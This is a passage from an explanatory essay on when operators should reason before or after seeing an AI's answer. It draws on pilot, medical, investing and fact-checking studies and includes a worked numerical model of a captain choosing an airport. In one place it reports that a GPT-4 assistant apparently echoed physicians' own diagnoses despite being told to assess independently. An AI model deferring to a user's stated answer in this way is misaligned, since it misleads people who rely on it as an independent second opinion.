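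These results are encouraging because they show fewer errors overall, not just fewer copied from a machine. A critique also gives people less to read if it appears only when something looks wrong. But the system needs the person's plan as input, so a captain would have to enter "Hanover" before it could flag a problem. It can flag only the kinds of problems its designers thought of. The pilots' tool did not account for traffic, so a critique based on the same data would not have warned about Hanover, and a captain might have taken the lack of a warning as approval.

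Language models can comment on reasoning that people write in their own words. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to choose investment funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants, in random order. With ExtendAI, participants wrote down the trades they planned and their reasons, and the model returned the text with its comments inserted. With RecommendAI, they pressed a button and received a list of funds to buy or sell.

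One participant had planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds. ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk, which the participant had not considered. On average, people looked at 20 of the 31 available funds with ExtendAI and 13 with RecommendAI. With RecommendAI, 45 per cent of people's trades came straight from its list. With ExtendAI, 23 per cent of their trades were not in their original plan.

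The portfolios were about equally good. Those made with ExtendAI were spread slightly better across countries and those made with RecommendAI slightly better across industries, but both differences were tiny compared with the variation between participants. Writing down a plan may itself help people think, and no group wrote one without receiving comments, so the experiment can't show how much the model's comments contributed. Reicherts and colleagues also instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds, so the two assistants differed in what they said as well as when they said it.

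Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some felt that recommendations excluded them from the decision, while others found ExtendAI's comments too general to act on. Participants who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to get little from the comments, and one said that someone with a strong belief will treat such feedback as "noise". The radiologists who answered first may have felt the same way.

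The comments helped most when people had a rough idea but had not settled on it. For crews who use FOR-DEC, the pause marked by the hyphen is a natural time for such comments, because by then they have thought of their own options but have not committed to one.

### What if there is no time?

Most of these designs give people something extra to read, write or click.

| Experiment | Forward-reasoning design | Time with that design | Time with an immediate recommendation |
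|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, all 12 houses | Evidence for every option | 18.1 minutes | 17.9 minutes |
| Kornowicz, one estimate | Evidence on request | 52 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Benk and Miller, one word puzzle | Evidence without a recommendation | 49 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Fogliato and colleagues, one X-ray | Answering first | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Swaroop and colleagues, one puzzle with a timer | Answering first | 55 seconds | 41 seconds |
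| Reicherts and colleagues, one round of investing | ExtendAI | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

Reading evidence seems to take time whether or not a recommendation comes with it. Both groups of house buyers in the table had evidence to read, and they took equally long. Kornowicz also tested a recommendation with evidence, and people took 57 seconds, slightly longer than with evaluative AI. So a bare recommendation may be quick mainly because it gives people little to read.

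Of the experiments in the table, only the one by Swaroop and colleagues put people under time pressure. People might often leave optional evidence unread under a deadline, since more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group did not always open it even without one.

A compulsory wait is the hardest of these measures to justify in an emergency. Simulator tests after the Hudson landing suggested that a delay of even half a minute can eliminate one of a crew's options. A designer could make the wait depend on the urgency of the decision, but the system would then have to judge that urgency correctly.

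When a disruption changes the problem, a system that provides evidence on request is little help to a captain who is still asking about the wrong airports, and a critique of her earlier plan would be out of date. A question such as "Do you still need the nearest runway?" might help her notice the change, if the designers had foreseen that kind of change.

Slower designs may be more useful before anything goes wrong. Participants spent more than eight minutes writing their plans for ExtendAI, and a captain would have that much time during a quiet cruise but not after losing both engines. A plan she wrote in advance would help only if it fitted the emergency that followed, as with the plans that pilots made with continuous support.

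## When is it better to start from the machine's answer?

Starting from the machine's answer is better when the machine is much more reliable than the operator in the case at hand, when its mistakes are easy to spot, or when there is no time to work out an answer. Otherwise the operator usually does better by reaching her own answer first and then comparing it with the machine's. This assumes she can tell which answer to believe when the two disagree, and people often can't.

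### The case for backward reasoning

People who think for themselves make mistakes too, like the pilots who found poorer routes unaided than the computer would have given them. Sometimes the right answer never occurs to them, and then thinking first doesn't help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases, half of the students using a language model. Those with the model named the right diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for the others. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3 per cent of the students with the model identified and none of the others did.

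Checking an answer can also take much less work than finding one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for court cases in which the defendant has not responded and a reviewer must check whether the claim meets the legal requirements. The tool gives citations, so a reviewer can look up the passage behind an answer. In 204 paired comparisons, reviewers using the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and saved time.

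Thinking first can also make people stubborn, as it did the veterinary radiologists who diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's assessment. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and an assistant based on GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own, and others afterwards. Physicians who saw it first scored 85 per cent overall and the others 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But they scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which are the parts that would affect a patient most.

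On its own, the AI averaged 87 per cent on these cases, while physicians without it scored 75 per cent. Starting from the machine's answer is easiest to defend when the machine outperforms people by this much.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a captain on her own would choose the right airport in 80 per cent of cases.

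If she reasons backward, she checks the aid's answer. She rejects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. When she rejects an answer, she decides alone and is right 80 per cent of the time.

If she reasons forward, she chooses an airport before looking at the aid's choice. She is equally likely to be wrong whether the aid is right or wrong. When only one of the two choices is right, she settles on it 80 per cent of the time.

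If the aid is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions and she reasons backward, she accepts 855 of its right answers. She rejects the other 45 but finds the right airport herself in 36 of those cases. She also catches 30 of the aid's 100 wrong answers and replaces 24 of those 30 with right ones. In total, she makes 915 right decisions.

When she reasons forward, she and the aid are both right 720 times. The aid alone is right 180 times, and she alone is right 80 times. She resolves 208 of these 260 disagreements correctly, so she makes 928 correct decisions in total.

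If the situation is abnormal and the aid is right only half the time, the same steps give 615 right decisions for backward reasoning and 800 for forward reasoning.

| Right decisions out of 1,000 | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Captain alone | 800 | 800 |
| Aid alone | 900 | 500 |
| Backward reasoning | 915 | 615 |
| Forward reasoning, then comparison | 928 | 800 |

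If *a* is the probability that the aid is right, the general formulas are:

backward = a × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8) + (1 − a) × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 + 0.75a

forward = 0.8a + 0.8 × [0.2a + 0.8 × (1 − a)] = 0.64 + 0.32a

Forward and backward reasoning are equally accurate when *a* is about 0.93. Forward reasoning is more accurate below that value, and backward reasoning is more accurate above it. Once the aid is right more than 96 per cent of the time, the captain would do better still to copy its answer without checking, because she would lose more right answers by rejecting them than she would gain by catching wrong ones.

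The result depends heavily on time. Suppose she takes three minutes to choose an airport and one minute to check or compare an answer. Forward reasoning takes four minutes. Backward reasoning takes one minute, plus three more if she rejects the answer, for an average of about 1.2 minutes with the 90 per cent aid. With that aid, forward reasoning yields only 13 more right decisions in 1,000, so it stops being worthwhile if each minute of delay lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than about half a percentage point. With the 50 per cent aid, that threshold is about 7.5 points.

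The aid's break-even reliability therefore falls as the penalty for delay rises. It is 93 per cent with no penalty, 87 per cent with a penalty of one point per minute, and 63 per cent with a penalty of five points per minute.

### How fragile is the result?

With the 90 per cent aid, the captain's advantage from thinking first depends on how she handles disagreements with it. She would resolve 69 per cent of them correctly by always siding with the aid, but she needs to resolve 75 per cent correctly to match backward reasoning. If she changed her mind in just 5 per cent of disagreements, as the veterinary radiologists did, she would make only 805 right decisions, hardly more than without an aid.

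The accuracy of backward reasoning likewise depends on how many wrong answers she catches. With the 90 per cent aid, she would need to catch about 46 per cent of them to match forward reasoning. The model assumes she catches 30 per cent, so she ends up right in 24 per cent of the cases in which the aid is wrong. That low figure is plausible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

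The same review describes recruiters who evaluated résumés less carefully when they had a better AI. If people check less as an aid improves, the catch rate falls just as the aid's record makes backward reasoning look safest. The model doesn't include this effect because it keeps the catch rate fixed.

The calculation also assumes that the captain's errors are independent of the aid's, which favours forward reasoning. If the captain, on her own, would be wrong in every case where the 90 per cent aid is wrong, forward reasoning would give 880 right decisions and backward reasoning 895, because her own answer could never correct the aid's.

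### When does agreement count as evidence?

If two people separately reach the same answer, each has a reason to be more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence if one of them saw the other's answer first, because that person might have agreed whatever the answer was.

If the model allows only two airports, the captain and the aid must agree whenever both are wrong. The 90 per cent aid's answer is then right 97 per cent of the time when she has chosen separately and agrees with it, but 92 per cent of the time when she has only checked and approved it. Her approval still makes the answer more likely to be right, because she rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. But when she approves an answer from the 50 per cent aid, it appears to have passed two tests yet is right only 58 per cent of the time.

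In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options by majority vote. He assumed that the members were competent and independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Under those assumptions, three people who are each right 80 per cent of the time will reach the right majority verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. If two of them copy the third, the group is right only 80 per cent of the time, even though its vote is unanimous.

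Working in separate rooms doesn't guarantee independence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors usually depend on shared evidence. If it misleads one juror, it will tend to mislead the others. A captain who relies on the same faulty forecast that her tablet uses may therefore choose the same wrong airport without seeing its recommendation. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in tension. For example, sharing good information makes people more competent but also gives their judgements a common source.

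The economist Alex Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. He suggested training AI tools to focus on information the human isn't already using. Such a tool might be less accurate on its own but more useful to someone who already has a view.

A user's answer can also influence the machine's. When physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues went first, they pasted their diagnoses into the assistant along with the case. The researchers had told the assistant to make its own assessment, but its answers still appeared to follow the physicians'. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. A captain who wants a second opinion from a language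 model should therefore leave her own answer out of the prompt.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses how much independence can help. In its model, a rule that combines two answers according to each party's confidence can beat the better party only if the two parties' errors are not too strongly correlated. The paper's simple formula for the limit on correlation holds only when both parties do little better than guessing, so it can't give a threshold for a reliable aid. The model also leaves out discussion, in which a person and a machine might reach an answer that neither had at the start.

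Philosophers have asked whether someone should keep weighing her own reasons once she has an expert's answer. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that if she would do better by following an authority than by using her own judgement, the authority's instruction should replace her reasons rather than be added to them. Linda Zagzebski later extended this argument to beliefs. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside can't tell when an expert has said something absurd. In the worked example, Raz's advice is right for an aid that is correct more than 96 per cent of the time. Lackey's objection applies when the captain meets an abnormal case and doesn't know it.

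### Do people with AI advice beat the AI alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers' 2024 review of 106 mostly older experiments had found a similar loss of 0.23 standard deviations.

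According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that earlier review found that combining humans and AI brought a gain of 0.46 when the human was better to begin with and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. This would be expected if people don't know when to give way to the AI.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination because researchers identify the better party after seeing both scores, so luck will tend to inflate the winner's score. An operator has to decide beforehand which to trust. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included the AI's performance on its own, and the experiments varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded rule-based aids, so their analysis doesn't cover tools like the one that recommended Hanover.

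In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the internet and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by following the AI.

This near tie combined two opposite effects. When the AI's confidence was high, people would have done better to copy its answer. When its confidence was low, they were right 62 per cent of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than chance. People mainly went wrong by overrating their own evidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 per cent were true.

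The researchers then tested several policies on 2,000 other people. Accuracy was 72.3 per cent when people decided every case with the AI's estimate. It rose to 74.9 per cent when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its estimate. When people decided those remaining cases without an individual estimate, accuracy was 74.7 per cent. So nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, and the AI's estimate added almost nothing to human judgement in the cases left to people.

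People have less to add when the AI is stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, judged 86.4 per cent of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people deciding with its advice would score 83.0 per cent, and that the best division of labour, with people deciding about one case in seven, would score 86.7 per cent. These predictions assume that people would react to Sol's estimates as earlier participants reacted to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol's real lead may be larger.

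Lie detection is another task in which human review lowers accuracy. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, with verdicts from a simulated AI. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the more accurate version of the AI scored about 0.90, and people using it scored 0.76. They departed from its verdict more when its stated confidence was higher, especially for verdicts of lying. Some overestimated their ability to spot lies. Others may have been reluctant to accuse an honest person, a reasonable concern that accuracy scores don't capture.

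There is now a dispute in medicine over whether such results justify removing the human. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, argues that physicians who correct an AI are likely to make its care worse. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence, including a study in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scored 76 per cent. It adds that one of the JAMA article's four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it. The head of the American Medical Association replied, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians "have to be in the loop".

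The loss from involving physicians varies. Everett and colleagues used the same written cases as the GPT-4 study, but their assistant explained where and why it disagreed with the physician. Physicians using it scored within a few points of the AI alone. They were also more used to such tools than the physicians in the earlier study, so the assistant's design may not fully explain the result.

Better answers on written cases do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

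### What should decide the choice?

How easily people can check the machine's answer can matter more than anything else. If the captain could catch 90 per cent of the aid's wrong answers, backward reasoning would give 963 right decisions in 1,000 with the 90 per cent aid and 855 with the 50 per cent one, beating forward reasoning even in the abnormal case. Zhang and colleagues propose asking whether users can detect an AI's errors with reasonable effort, whether they can correct them, and whether an error that slips through would do serious harm. Users can detect and correct a wrong translation of a hotel menu, and missing the error would do no serious harm. A recommendation to fly to a crowded airport may be hard to recognise as wrong because the screen doesn't show the problem, and hard to correct because fuel is limited, and the consequences could be severe.

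People may not check an answer more accurately just because it looks easier to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave people a new display for reviewing the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. To measure how often people catch errors, a designer has to plant wrong answers and count how many of them people notice.

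A captain also has to judge the aid's reliability for the case at hand, since its average comes mostly from familiar cases. If she can recognise an abnormal case, she should check the aid's answer in normal cases and reason forward first in abnormal ones. If she can't tell them apart, she needs one policy for both. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time in normal cases and 50 per cent in abnormal ones, and each minute of delay loses one point. Always reasoning forward is then better if more than about one case in twelve is abnormal.

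Forward reasoning has an advantage when the operator has, and thinks of, context that the aid lacks. The pilots who remembered the other aircraft leaving Hamburg had information that could correct the tool's advice. A widely used aid can also create a problem that it doesn't account for. If every crew bound for Hamburg followed the same tool, its advice would help fill the airport at Hanover.

With very little time left, an operator may have to start from whatever answer is available. But she can do much of the thinking earlier. If the captain in the example chose an airport during the cruise, she would need only one minute in the emergency to compare it with the aid's choice. If her plan still fitted the situation, she would get the accuracy of forward reasoning in less time than backward reasoning takes on average.

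Her skill matters too, and a policy of starting from the machine's answer may reduce it. If years of checking the aid's answers lowered her own accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, backward reasoning would become the better choice with the 90 per cent aid, by 908 right decisions to 902. An airline that looked only at normal flights might conclude that its policy had been right all along. In abnormal cases she would still do better to think first, but she would be right 75 per cent of the time instead of 80.
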